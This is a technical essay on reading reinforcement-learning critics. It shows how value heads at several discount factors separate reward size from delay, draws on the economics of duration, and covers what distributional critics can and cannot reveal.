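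So a simulation that matches the critic's value is good evidence about both the size and the delay of the reward. If the simulated agent collects 10 in five steps and the critic outputs 5.90, there is little reason to think the critic reached that number some other way, though it could have. When the two disagree, the critic's values at other discount factors could help show what it has learned.

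### Fewer rewards or later ones in Crafter

The Crafter agent from the first section is a useful test because its designers publish the sizes of all its rewards. A reader still doesn't know how many achievements the critic is predicting, or when it predicts they will happen.

Naderi and colleagues claim that the critic tracks a finite supply of rewards, and they support this with the inventory test. For each episode pair, they took one observation from a fifth of the way through an episode and another from four fifths of the way through. They then swapped the 12 inventory entries and left health, food, water, terrain and nearby creatures unchanged. The late-game inventory lowered the value in 89.1 per cent of pairs.

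The result is strong evidence that the critic's output depends on the inventory, but it doesn't show whether the value falls because fewer rewards remain or because they come later. An agent with a full inventory has fewer achievements left to collect, and those that remain, such as the diamond, are the hardest and generally take the longest. Either fact would lower the value, and the test counts only how often it falls. At the study's γ of 0.99, halving the remaining rewards lowers the value as much as delaying all of them by 69 steps, in a game where the median episode lasts 632 steps.

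The diamond test doesn't help tell reward size from delay, because Naderi and colleagues chose states in which the agent was about to mine the diamond. They say the test concerns only diamonds within immediate reach.

Their plant experiment comes closer to varying the delay. The agent earns a point for eating a ripe plant, and the researchers replaced the ripe plant in front of it with an unripe one that might ripen later. The value fell in 99.31 per cent of 1,883 states, by 0.652 on average. If the rest of the future stayed the same, about 0.348 of the point remained in the critic's value. That remainder fits a certain meal in 105 steps and a 35 per cent chance of a meal almost at once equally well, and both are plausible.

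Naderi and colleagues list the single output as a limitation and suggest replacing it with a structured vector. That vector would capture the separate components of the observation, but would not by itself show when the rewards arrive. The reward logs from their 10,000 episodes could show whether late-game rewards are fewer, later or both, but not which of these the critic had learned.

### Language models trained without discounting

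Critics for language models often avoid confusing reward size with delay by not discounting future rewards. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies critics used to train models to solve mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the answer so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model receives a reward of 1 at the end if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. With this reward and γ = 1, the value is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly.

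In this case, a value of 0.60 means a 60 per cent chance of success, with no other combination of size and delay to consider. But it doesn't indicate the remaining length, so the model could be 50 tokens from the end or 5,000.

Following the value along the answer doesn't reveal the length either. With no discounting and no reward before the end, the one-step formula reduces to V(s) = E[V(s′)]. The value doesn't tend to rise as the end gets closer, and it changes only when a new token makes success more or less likely.

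In practice the critics are poor at tracking even those movements. Wang and colleagues estimated the true probabilities of success by generating 128 continuations from each of nine points in every sampled answer, about 5.9 million in all. They checked whether a standard critic's value moved in the same direction as the estimate between neighbouring points. It did so 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last, which is no better than chance. In one answer, a false claim cut the estimated chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036.

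Their own critic computes its value by summing a contribution from each token. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction right 52.71 per cent of the time, compared with 50.70 per cent for a standard critic trained with the same loss. That is an improvement, but a small rise or fall in either critic's output is still weak evidence.

Adding a value at a second discount factor would recover some information about length. As a worked example, suppose that two accurate value heads, trained for the same policy, give 0.60 at γ = 1 and 0.33 at γ = 0.999. Let T be the number of tokens left on a successful run. The second value is 0.60 times the average of 0.999ᵀ over successful runs, so that average is 0.33/0.60, or 0.55. If every successful run had the same length, it would be

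$$T = \frac{\ln 0.55}{\ln 0.999} \approx 598$$

If the lengths vary, their average must be greater than this, for the same reason as with the agent that took one step or twelve. For example, half the successful runs could need 100 more tokens and the other half about 1,633. The average of 0.999ᵀ would still be 0.55, but the average length would be about 866. The two values therefore imply an average remaining length of at least about 598 tokens on successful runs (the next section gives the general formula for a pair of discount factors). We can't infer the length of unsuccessful runs from these values, because those runs earn 0 at every discount factor however long they last.

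## Separating size from delay with a second and third discount factor

In the language-model example, the value at γ = 0.999 gave some information about length because the value at γ = 1 had already given the chance of success. The approach also works when neither discount factor is 1. A single reward has two unknowns, its size and its delay. The values of one state under the same policy at two different discount factors give two equations, which are enough to find both.

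### Solving for one reward

Suppose a critic has value heads at γ₁ and γ₂, and the future holds one reward of size r at delay t. Accurate heads then output

$$V_1 = \gamma_1^{\,t}\, r \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_2 = \gamma_2^{\,t}\, r$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes r and leaves V₁/V₂ = (γ₁/γ₂)ᵗ. Taking logarithms gives the delay, and putting the delay back into the equation for V₁ gives the size:

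$$t = \frac{\ln(V_1/V_2)}{\ln(\gamma_1/\gamma_2)} \qquad r = \frac{V_1}{\gamma_1^{\,t}}$$

A reward of 10 at delay 5 has a value of 5.905 at γ = 0.9 and 9.510 at γ = 0.99. The logarithm of 5.905/9.510 is −0.477, and the logarithm of 0.9/0.99 is −0.0953, so the delay t is their ratio, 5. Dividing 5.905 by 0.9⁵ then gives the reward size, 10.

The delay can be calculated from the ratio of the two values alone. As Masset and colleagues note, the pattern of values across discount factors stays the same whatever the size of the reward. Increasing the reward from 10 to 1,000 at delay 5 would multiply both values by 100 and leave their ratio unchanged.

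The same cancellation helps with a critic that is still learning. Suppose both heads started at zero and have moved 57 per cent of the way to their correct values. They output 3.37 and 5.42, and the formula still gives a delay of 5, although the size comes out as 5.70 instead of 10. According to Masset and colleagues, this works only if the heads start from similar estimates and learn in similar ways.

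The table applies the formula to the five futures that a critic with γ = 0.9 values at 5.90.

| Future | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Calculated delay | Calculated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.90 now | 5.90 | 5.90 | 0 | 5.90 |
| 10 at delay 5 | 5.90 | 9.51 | 5 | 10 |
| 16.94 at delay 10 | 5.90 | 15.32 | 10 | 16.94 |
| A 50 per cent chance of 33.87 at delay 10 | 5.90 | 15.32 | 10 | 16.94 |
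| 0.59 on every step, for ever | 5.90 | 59.05 | 24.2 | 75.3 |

The value at γ = 0.99 separates most of these futures. The certain 16.94 and the gamble on 33.87 still have the same value, and no further discount factor will separate them, because their average reward is the same at every delay (the next section covers this).

The formula assumes a single reward, so in the last row it treats a steady stream of small rewards as one reward of 75.3 that arrives after 24.2 steps. The fractional delay suggests that the assumption is wrong, since a single reward with a fixed delay must arrive on a whole step. But the formula can also give a wrong delay that is close to a whole number.

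The formula works well on the simplified taxi task, where a slow, safe trip and a quick, risky one both had a value of 1.44 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the slow trip has a value of 15.56 and the quick one 3.72. From these values, the formula gives a reward of 20 at a delay of 25 for the slow trip and a reward of 4.12 at a delay of 10 for the quick one. A reader who knows that a drop-off earns 20 can tell from the 4.12 that the quick trip isn't certain to end in one.

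### What the slope of the plot means

A plot makes it easier to see when the formula can be trusted. For a single positive reward, taking the logarithm of V = γᵗr gives

$$\ln V = \ln r + t \ln \gamma$$

A plot of ln V against ln γ is a straight line. Its slope is the delay, and its height at γ = 1, where ln γ is 0, is the logarithm of the reward's size. The formula for t gives the slope of the line through two points.

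Most futures contain more than one reward, so the plot is usually a curve. As long as no average reward is negative, its slope is the value-weighted mean delay, an average in which each delay counts in proportion to its reward's discounted contribution. This is because raising γ by 1 per cent raises the contribution of a reward at delay t by about t per cent, so the percentage rise in the whole value is the weighted average of the delays.

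To derive it exactly, write x for ln γ, so that γᵗ equals $e^{tx}$ and V is the sum of the terms $m_t e^{tx}$. Differentiating with respect to x multiplies each term by t. Since the derivative of ln V is the derivative of V divided by V,

$$\frac{d \ln V}{d \ln \gamma} = \frac{\sum_t t\,\gamma^t m_t}{\sum_t \gamma^t m_t}$$

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 at delay 2 contributes 4.05 to the value, and a reward of 5 at delay 10 contributes 1.74. The mean delay weighted by these contributions is (2 × 4.05 + 10 × 1.74)/5.79, or 4.41 steps. This is lower than the undiscounted average of 6 because the earlier reward makes up most of the value.

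Economists have used this quantity since the 1930s, and in finance it is called Macaulay duration. In *The Concept of Long Term Interest Rates*, Macaulay (1938) wanted to measure the length of a loan. He rejected the date of the last payment because it doesn't depend on the earlier payments. Instead he used the average time to payment, weighting each payment by its present value, which is its amount discounted at the loan's interest rate. An interest rate of i per period corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + i), so 5 per cent a year corresponds to γ = 0.952.

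In *Value and Capital*, Hicks derived the same average by asking how much the value of a stream of payments changes with the discount factor. Economists call a ratio of percentage changes an elasticity, and it is normally a pure number. Hicks admits that readers may be surprised that this elasticity is a length of time, and attributes this to compound interest.

Hicks also calculates the mean delay for a constant, endless stream, which in the notation used here is γ/(1 − γ), or 9 steps at γ = 0.9 and 99 steps at γ = 0.99. He uses this as a benchmark: payments tend to grow over time if their mean delay is longer (he calls this a crescendo) and to shrink if it is shorter. The pair of rewards of 5 has a mean delay of 4.41 steps, well below 9, because nothing comes after delay 10.

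### Why the curve bends upwards

Sawa (1966), in *On the "Average Period" of J. R. Hicks*, pictures the mean delay as the balance point of a beam marked with delays. The weight hanging at each mark equals the discounted payment due then. Raising γ increases every weight except the one at 0, and it increases the more distant weights by a larger proportion, so the balance point moves outwards.

Sawa also proves this algebraically. Let $w_i$ be the share of the value that comes from delay i. Written in terms of ln γ, his result is

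$$\frac{d(\text{mean delay})}{d \ln \gamma} = \sum_{i<j} (j-i)^2\, w_i w_j$$

The right-hand side adds up the squared gap between every pair of delays, weighted by their shares of the value, which gives the variance of the delays. If no reward is negative, this variance can't be negative either, so the slope never falls as γ rises. A single reward has no gaps, so its plot stays straight. The plot bends more sharply when the rewards are more spread out in time.

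This has two consequences for anyone using the two-value formula on rewards that are never negative:

- The calculated delay lies between the mean delays at the two discount factors. For the steady income those are 9 and 99 steps, and the formula gave 24.2.
- The calculated size is a lower limit on the total expected reward. The formula extends a straight line to γ = 1, and a curve that bends upwards ends on or above that line. The steady income has no finite total, so the 75.3 is certainly an underestimate.

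The exact height of the plot at γ = 1 is the logarithm of the total expected reward, if the total is finite.

A mean delay at a single discount factor can mislead when one reward is very distant. Macaulay gives the example of two payments of $1 at an interest rate of 5 per cent, with the first due in a year. If the second is due in year 10, the mean delay is about 4.5 years. The mean rises to 6.7 years if the second payment is due in year 27, but falls to 5.1 if it is due in year 50 and to less than 2 if it is due in year 100. Macaulay accepts this as reasonable, since the present value of the second payment is by then tiny.

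Someone reading a critic may care a good deal about that distant reward, and a head with a higher discount factor would reveal it. With rewards of 1 at delays of 1 and 100 steps, the mean delay is 1.8 steps at γ = 0.952 and 27.7 steps at γ = 0.99. A jump like this shows that the near reward is not the only one.

### Two rewards that look like one

The rewards of 5 at delays 2 and 10 have a combined value of 5.793 at γ = 0.9 and 9.422 at γ = 0.99. From these values, the formula gives a single reward of 9.92 at delay 5.10. The size is close to the true total of 10, but no reward arrives near step 5. A user who planned to intervene at step 4 would already have missed half of the reward.

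A value at a third discount factor exposes the mistake. The table compares the actual future with the single reward that the formula suggests.

| γ | Actual value | Value of 9.92 at delay 5.10 | Actual mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.255 | 0.289 | 2.03 |
| 0.9 | 5.793 | 5.793 | 4.41 |
| 0.95 | 7.506 | 7.634 | 5.19 |
| 0.99 | 9.422 | 9.422 | 5.84 |
| 1 | 10.000 | 9.918 | 6.00 |

At γ = 0.5 the actual value is more than four times the predicted one. A reward at delay 2 keeps a quarter of its weight there, while one at delay 5 keeps about 3 per cent, so the head at 0.5 is strongly affected by early rewards. The heads at 0.95 and 1 would have been much less useful, because their actual and predicted values differ by less than 2 per cent.

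Because the curve bends upwards, the actual value should lie above the prediction when the third discount factor is outside the original pair, and below it when the third is between them. A gap in the opposite direction means that either some of the rewards are negative or at least one head is wrong.

A third value shows that the rewards are spread out over time, but not how. Two rewards have four unknowns, two sizes and two delays, and three values can't determine them all. The third value may still be enough to rule out the future the reader was most worried about, which is usually easier than working out the right one.

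The choice of discount factors also matters. Suppose the reader had added a head at γ = 0.75 instead of 0.99 to distinguish the two futures worth 5.90. Its values would be nearly identical, at 2.36 for the steady income of 0.59 and 2.37 for the reward of 10 at delay 5. Applying the formula to the steady income's values at 0.9 and 0.75 gives a single reward of 10.03 at delay 5.03, so the reader would mistake the steady income for a reward of 10 in five steps. A head at 0.99 separates the two futures, with values of 59.05 and 9.51, because the steady income continues long after step 5.

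A very low discount factor can be just as unhelpful. If the first reward is 20 steps away, a head at γ = 0.5 keeps about a millionth of it. The discount factors have to suit the delays the reader wants to compare. It makes sense to list the plausible futures, compute their values at several discount factors, and train heads at the discount factors where those values differ most.

### When some of the rewards are penalties

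The plot fails when the profile mixes positive and negative rewards. The earlier agent that loses 1 now and gains 1.524 at delay 4 has a value of 0 at γ = 0.9 and a negative value at any lower γ, and neither zero nor a negative number has a real logarithm. At γ = 0.99 the value is 0.464, which still distinguishes this future from one with no rewards.

The mean delay is misleading here. At γ = 0.99 the slope formula gives 12.6 steps, although the last reward arrives at step 4. The result can fall outside the range of actual delays because the penalty has a negative weight in the average. The two-value formula has the same problem. From the values 0.241 at γ = 0.95 and 0.464 at γ = 0.99, it gives a reward of 0.54 at a delay of 15.8 steps. Both values are positive, so a reader can't tell from them that a penalty is involved.

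The plain values can still reveal some penalties. If every average reward is positive or zero, raising γ cannot lower the value, so a value that falls as γ rises means the critic predicts a penalty somewhere after the current step.

This test detects the possible loss in the earlier example, where the agent gets 9.39 now and has a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 at delay 10. The value drops from 5.90 at γ = 0.9 to 0.35 at γ = 0.99, where the average loss of 10 keeps 90 per cent of its weight. A rising value doesn't rule out a penalty, though. The value also rises with γ for the agent that loses 1 and later gains 1.524.

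One remedy would be to train separate sets of heads for gains and penalties, with several discount factors in each set. Each set would then have its own plot with a meaningful slope. Towers and colleagues describe earlier work by Juozapaitis and colleagues that similarly splits a Q-value by the source of the reward, giving coins and treasure, for example, separate outputs.

### The drone again

The drone in the first section chooses between one route with a chest at delay 4 and another with four coins at delays 1 to 4. Q-values at a second discount factor also distinguish these two routes.

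| Route | Q-value at γ = 0.95 | Q-value at γ = 0.99 | Calculated size | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the chest | 3.26 | 3.84 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Down, past the coins | 3.52 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 2.46 |

The calculations use the unrounded Q-values. Both routes earn about 4 points in total, but the points on the lower route come about a step and a half sooner on average. This supports the explanation Towers and colleagues would like such a drone to give, that the totals are equal and the drone goes down because discounting favours earlier rewards.

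The two readings aren't enough to show that the lower route has four coins. The delay of 2.46 is not a whole number, so the points can't all arrive at one fixed step, but they could arrive together at step 2 on some runs and step 3 on others. A third Q-value, at γ = 0.5, would help distinguish these cases. At that discount factor, a single reward of 4.00 at delay 2.46 would be worth 0.73, 4 points arriving together at either step 2 or step 3 would be worth about 0.77, and the four coins are worth 0.94. For the upper route, the single-reward prediction and the actual Q-value are both 0.25, as they should be for a single chest.

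### The discount factor at which a preference flips

A reader who knows the size and delay of the reward for each of two actions can also work out how patient an agent would have to be to choose differently. Suppose one action brings a reward of size a at delay s, and the other brings a larger reward of size b at a later delay t. The two have the same value when γˢa = γᵗb, which gives

$$\gamma^* = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/(t-s)}$$

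An agent takes the earlier reward if its discount factor is below γ* and waits for the later one if it is above. For 5 at delay 1 against 10 at delay 8, γ* is 0.5 to the power of 1/7, or about 0.906. At γ = 0.9, the earlier reward has a discounted value of 4.50 and the later one 4.30. At γ = 0.99, the values are 4.95 and 9.23. The two values are close at γ = 0.9, so a fairly small error in the critic could reverse that agent's choice.

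Fisher uses a similar comparison for investments in *Theory of Interest*, where he calculates a "rate of return over cost" from the differences between two possible income streams. In the example, the agent gives up 5 at delay 1 to gain 10 at delay 8, which is a return of 10.4 per cent per step and corresponds to a discount factor of 1/1.104, again 0.906.

Some preferences never flip. The drone's Q-value for down minus its Q-value for up is γ + γ² + γ³ − 3γ⁴, which factorises as

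$$\gamma(1-\gamma)(1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2)$$

Every factor is positive when γ is between 0 and 1, so the drone always prefers the coins. At γ = 1 the two routes tie. Raising γ would weaken the drone's preference but never reverse it, whereas the agent choosing between 5 and 10 would switch its choice if γ were only slightly higher.

*What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) calculates the discount factors for which an agent's policy is the best one, assuming that an observer knows the environment, its rewards and the whole policy. Its introductory example is a choice between a reward of 1 now with nothing afterwards, and nothing now with a reward of 1 on every later step. These options are worth 1 and γ/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers the first when γ is below 1/2 and the second when γ is above it.

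Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues build their method on a theorem by Smallwood. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. The policies on either side of a boundary differ in only one state. In a four-state example, the best policy changes near γ = 0.38 and again near 0.91. The researchers call these boundaries indifference points, and note that two policies can have more than one such point between them.

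For example, one action might bring a reward of 4 now and 10 at delay 2, while another brings 13 at delay 1. Both are worth 6.5 at γ = 0.5 and 10.4 at γ = 0.8. Between those two discount factors, an agent prefers the second action. Below 0.5 it prefers the first because the 4 comes immediately, and above 0.8 it prefers the first because its total of 14 is larger.

Preference flips are also why both value heads must evaluate the same policy. Suppose the agent acts on γ = 0.9 and takes the 5 at delay 1, but a designer trains the head at γ = 0.99 to value whichever action is best at its own discount factor. The heads output 4.50 and 9.23, and the formula gives a reward of 9.95 at delay 7.5, although the agent will collect 5 on the next step. If the head at 0.99 had valued the agent's actual choice, it would have output 4.95, and the formula would have given 5 at delay 1.

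### How many discount factors are enough

The number of discount factors at which two futures have equal value also determines how many heads a reader needs to tell them apart. By Descartes' rule of signs, which Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues mention as a way to count indifference points, the two futures can have equal value at no more positive discount factors than the number of times the difference between their expected rewards changes sign as delay increases, ignoring zeros.

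For two different single rewards, the list changes sign at most once, so the rewards can have the same discounted value at no more than one discount factor. This is why the two-value formula always works for single rewards.

Subtracting the single reward of 9.92 at delay 5.10 from the rewards of 5 at delays 2 and 10 gives differences that are plus, minus, plus in order of delay. The rule also holds for fractional delays, so these two sign changes allow the futures to agree at no more than two discount factors. They already agree at 0.9 and 0.99, so any third discount factor must separate them. The steady income and the reward of 10 at delay 5 also give two sign changes. They agree at 0.9 and at about 0.748, so the head at 0.75 was a bad choice because it was too close to the second point of agreement.

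Three heads can still fail if the rival futures are more complicated. Compare these two:

- 1.836 at delay 1 and 1 at delay 3
- 0.4455 now and 2.39 at delay 2

Both futures have a value of 1.043 at γ = 0.5, 2.381 at γ = 0.9 and 2.788 at γ = 0.99. Their differences change sign three times, and the reward sizes in the example are chosen so that the three discount factors at which the values match are those of the heads. A fourth head at γ = 0.1 would easily distinguish the futures, with values of 0.18 and 0.47, because only one of them includes a reward on the current step. Masset and colleagues explain that, in principle, values at enough different discount factors determine the whole expected-reward profile.

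## What stays hidden at every discount factor

Two futures can have the same expected reward at every time step and still differ in ways a user would care about, such as how likely the reward is or where it comes from. Adding value heads with other discount factors doesn't help tell them apart.

### Equal profiles give equal values

The value at any γ is the sum $m_0 + \gamma m_1 + \gamma^2 m_2 + \cdots$, which depends on the future only through $m_t$, the average reward at each delay $t$. Two futures with the same average reward at every delay therefore have the same value at every γ.

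If the rewards are bounded, the values also determine the whole profile. At γ = 0, the value is $m_0$. Subtracting $m_0$ from the value and dividing by γ gives a sum that approaches $m_1$ as γ approaches 0, and repeating the procedure gives $m_2$, $m_3$ and the later terms. The critic that Towers and colleagues trained to predict the reward at each future step therefore misses the same information as a large set of value heads, because its outputs are also averages.

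### A sure 10 or a long shot at 1,000

The table compares three futures in which any reward arrives at delay 5.

| Future | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Returns on single runs at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain 10 | 5.90 | 9.51 | Always 5.90 |
| A 50 per cent chance of 20 | 5.90 | 9.51 | 11.81 or 0 |
| A 1 per cent chance of 1,000 | 5.90 | 9.51 | 590.49 or 0 |

All three have an average reward of 10 at delay 5 and 0 at every other delay. The two-value formula therefore gives a reward of 10 at delay 5 each time, which is wrong for every run of the long shot, both the 99 in 100 that lose and the 1 in 100 that wins.

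Adding a second discount factor can reveal a difference in delay that is easily mistaken for a difference in risk. Suppose one option is a certain 5.90 now and the other is a 50 per cent chance of 20 at delay 5. Both have a value of 5.90 at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 their values are 5.90 and 9.51, respectively. The values differ at γ = 0.99 because the gamble is five steps away. A certain 10 at delay 5 has the same value as the gamble at both discount factors.

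If the reader knows the size of the reward, the profile gives its probability. For example, if every reward is 1 and the agent can collect at most one per step, an average of 0.6 at some delay means a 60 per cent chance of a reward at that delay. Towers and colleagues use their predictions this way in some environments to estimate an agent's confidence that it will collect a reward.

When the sizes are unknown, a simple remedy is to train another value head to count rewards, using the same policy and discount factor but a training signal of 1 whenever a reward arrives, whatever its size. At γ = 0.9, its outputs for the three futures in the table would be 0.590, 0.295 and 0.0059. Dividing the ordinary value by the count gives 10, 20 and 1,000, the size of the reward when it comes. But the count doesn't help if the size varies. A certain reward of 10 and an even chance of 5 or 15 both give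 a count of 0.590.

Simulated runs also reveal gambles, but it takes many runs to detect rare rewards. In 100 runs of the long shot, there is a 37 per cent chance that the reward of 1,000 never appears.

### One reward or two

The previous section used an example with rewards of 5 at delays 2 and 10. Suppose a reader has enough heads to recover that profile exactly. At least three futures fit it:

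- The agent receives 5 at delay 2 and another 5 at delay 10 on every run.
- A coin flip decides whether the agent receives 10 at delay 2 or 10 at delay 10.
- The agent has a 50 per cent chance of 10 at delay 2 and a separate 50 per cent chance of 10 at delay 10.

The total reward is always 10 if the agent receives both 5s or if one coin flip decides between the two delays. If each delay has its own separate chance of a reward, the total can be 0, 10 or 20.

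The difference matters to someone who wants to interrupt the agent at step 4. If one coin decides, a reward of 10 is certain to follow if nothing arrived at delay 2, and no reward is left to come if the agent collected 10 then. If the chances are separate, the later reward is 50 per cent likely either way. The profile can't distinguish these cases because it contains an average for each delay and no information about which rewards occur together.

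### Gains and losses on the same step

A second discount factor can reveal an immediate penalty that cancels a later reward, because changing γ changes their relative weights. It can't reveal a gain and a loss that cancel at the same delay. For example, an equal chance of gaining or losing 10 at delay 5 has an expected reward of 0, so its value is 0 at every γ, the same as a future with no rewards.

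A guaranteed gain of 10 and a guaranteed loss of 10 on the same step are even harder to detect. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for dropping off a parcel and loses 10 for hitting a wall as it does so. The environment adds these and returns a reward of 0. Every run has a return of 0, so even the full distribution of returns would not reveal the gain or the loss. The reader needs the two amounts from before the environment added them.

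The source of a reward can be invisible for the same reason. If the robot earns 10 for delivering to either of two houses and both are five steps away, the rewards are identical on every run. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* gives an example of this, in which two branches give the same rewards.

### Predicting the return distribution

A distributional critic predicts the probability of each possible return instead of only the average return. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) describes a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of returns, called atoms. The version used for Atari games has 51 atoms, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The value is the average of the atoms, weighted by their probabilities.

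Training follows the same idea as ordinary temporal-difference learning. After each step, the algorithm builds a target distribution from the critic's prediction for the next state:

1. It multiplies every atom by γ, which shrinks the distribution towards 0.
2. It adds the reward from the current step, which shifts the distribution.
3. The shifted atoms usually fall between the atoms on the list, so it divides the probability of each between its two nearest neighbours, giving more to the closer one.
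4. It adjusts the network to bring the predicted probabilities for the old state closer to the target. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier.

Suppose the atoms are whole numbers, γ is 0.9, the current reward is 0, and the critic predicts an even chance of 8 or 0 from the next state. Discounting shrinks the 8 to 7.2, so the algorithm puts 40 percentage points of its probability on 7 and 10 on 8. The other 50 stay at 0. The target's average is 3.6, which is correct because it equals 0.9 times the next state's average of 4.

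An accurate distributional critic easily separates the gambles on 20 and 1,000 from the certain 10, because their returns at γ = 0.9 are the ones in the last column of the table. It also separates the futures with rewards at delays 2 and 10. Two certain 5s always return 5.79, while one coin flip gives either 8.10 or 3.49. (At γ = 1 both futures return 10 on every run, so a distributional critic without discounting couldn't distinguish them.)

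But with only one discount factor, such a critic still doesn't distinguish size from delay. At γ = 0.9, a guaranteed reward of 10 at delay 5 and a guaranteed immediate reward of 5.90 both have a return of 5.90. The critic can also fail to distinguish uncertain timing from uncertain size. The coin flip between 10 at delay 2 and 10 at delay 10 has the same return distribution as a coin flip between immediate rewards of 8.10 and 3.49.

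An example from Bellemare and colleagues shows why the shape of the return distribution is useful. In Space Invaders, three actions made the agent fire its laser too early and eventually lose the game. For those actions, the distributional critic assigned a significant probability to a return of 0 and kept it separate from the higher returns that follow survival. An ordinary critic would have averaged these returns into a single value that never occurs.

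Bellemare and colleagues stress that the spread in a return distribution describes randomness in the environment and the policy, not the agent's uncertainty about the environment. A critic with little training may predict a narrow distribution and be wrong. The predicted distribution also depends on what the agent can observe. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on parts of the game's memory that the agent can't see, and the predicted distribution had two peaks over five consecutive frames. The agent's observations also don't include past rewards, so it couldn't stop predicting the reward even after receiving it.

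### When the predicted spread is misleading

The third step of the algorithm can add spread to a guaranteed return. With whole-number atoms and γ = 0.9, repeating the steps for a guaranteed reward of 10 at delay 5 gives a 30 per cent chance of a return of 5, 50 per cent for 6, 18 per cent for 7 and about 1 per cent for 8 or more. The average is still 5.90, but a reader could mistake the guaranteed reward for a mild gamble. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that many of their Atari distributions looked close to bell curves although the games involve no randomness, and they suspected that this repeated rounding was the cause. More closely spaced atoms reduce the effect.

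The range of atoms also matters, because the algorithm moves any return above the top atom down to it. With a top atom of 10, it would cut the long shot's 1,000 to 10 on the step where the reward arrives. Discounting over the five earlier steps would then shrink the 10 to about 5.90, so the critic would predict a 1 per cent chance of about 5.90 and a value of 0.059, when the correct value is 5.90.

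A critic can have the correct average but the wrong distribution. In *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) trace one cause to learning from single steps. The true target is a mixture over every possible next state, but each update uses only the state that occurred. These updates are still correct on average under some measures of the difference between two distributions, but not under others, such as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

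Debes and Tuytelaars tested this on a chain of states where each move forward has a one-in-ten chance of sending the agent back to the start. Critics with biased corrections predicted the return distribution much less accurately, but the gap largely disappeared when the researchers used the full mixture as the target. In other tests, these critics could predict the average accurately while their predicted distributions collapsed. One such method also did very well on Atari games, so playing well is poor evidence that a critic predicts risks correctly.

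When the distribution is accurate, a user can ask questions the designer never planned for. In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) train a critic to predict the distribution of a trader's total profit or loss, and only then apply a risk preference such as expected shortfall, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

The earlier agent receives 9.39 now and has a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 at delay 10. Without discounting, its average return is −0.61, but its expected shortfall over the worst tenth of runs is −90.61. The critic that Cherrat and colleagues use has no discounting, so a user would learn from it that a large loss is possible, but not that the loss is ten steps away.

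### Return distributions at several discount factors

Extra discount factors reveal delay and return distributions reveal risk, so combining them is natural. Moghimi and colleagues train a return distribution at each of several discount factors, but their goal is to choose better actions, not to interpret a critic.

The combination works well if each run contains at most one reward. At γ = 0.99, the coin flip between 10 at delay 2 and 10 at delay 10 has returns of 9.80 and 9.04, while the immediate gamble still has returns of 8.10 and 3.49. The reader can apply the two-value formula to each outcome of the coin flip separately. Pairing its return of 8.10 at γ = 0.9 with 9.80 gives a delay of 2, and pairing 3.49 with 9.04 gives a delay of 10. Both outcomes have a probability of one half, so the reader should also try the opposite pairing, but that gives delays of 1.16 and 10.84, which are not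 whole numbers.

The general result takes a little more algebra. Let X be the size of the reward on a run, T its delay, and $G_\gamma = \gamma^T X$ the return. For any whole number n from 1 upwards,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G_\gamma^{\,n}\right] = \sum_{t \ge 0} (\gamma^{n})^{t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[X^n \mathbf{1}_{T=t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{T=t}$ is 1 on runs where the reward arrives at delay t and 0 otherwise. For each n, the sum has the same form as an ordinary value, with γⁿ in place of γ and $\mathbb{E}[X^n \mathbf{1}_{T=t}]$ in place of $m_t$. The sums at enough discount factors therefore determine all of these averages. If the reward sizes are bounded, the averages for all n determine the probability of each size at each delay.

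If no reward can arrive later than delay H, then H + 1 different positive discount factors are enough in theory. (Work on dopamine neurons in mice, covered in the section on experiments, also treats the size and timing of a reward as a joint distribution.)

### A counterexample with three rewards

The argument fails when a run can contain several rewards, because raising the return to a power multiplies rewards from different steps together. The following example shows that information can then be lost at every discount factor.

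Suppose the agent receives rewards at delays 0, 1 and 2. Each has an average of 0, and together they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. Such a distribution depends only on the averages, the variances and the covariances, which measure how far pairs of rewards rise and fall together. Compare two versions:

- **Linked rewards:** the variances are 1, 1 and 1, and the rewards at delays 0 and 2 have a covariance of 0.25.
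- **Separate rewards:** the variances are 1, 1.5 and 1, and there are no covariances.

The return in each case is $R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2$. Leaving out the covariances that are 0 in both versions, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_0) + \gamma^2\left[\operatorname{Var}(R_1) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(R_0, R_2)\right] + \gamma^4 \operatorname{Var}(R_2)$$

The bracket is 1 + 2 × 0.25 for the linked rewards and 1.5 + 0 for the separate ones, so the variance is 1 + 1.5γ² + γ⁴ for both. A sum of jointly Gaussian rewards is Gaussian, and both returns have an average of 0, so their distributions are identical at every γ. However, a good first step makes a good third step more likely only when the rewards are linked. The reader cannot determine which version is true from the return distributions at each γ, taken individually.

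The return distributions at all discount factors don't always determine the joint distribution of the three rewards on a run. The rewards are the coordinates of a point in space, and the return depends only on the point's position along the direction (1, γ, γ²). By a classical theorem of Cramér and Wold, the distributions along all directions determine the joint distribution. *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2022) shows that six well-chosen directions are enough for three Gaussian variables. Discount factors can't supply a suitable six, because the second entry of (1, γ, γ²) squared always equals the first times the third. This relation violates the theorem's condition, and the paper's second theorem guarantees that whenever the condition fails, two different joint distributions match along all the given directions.

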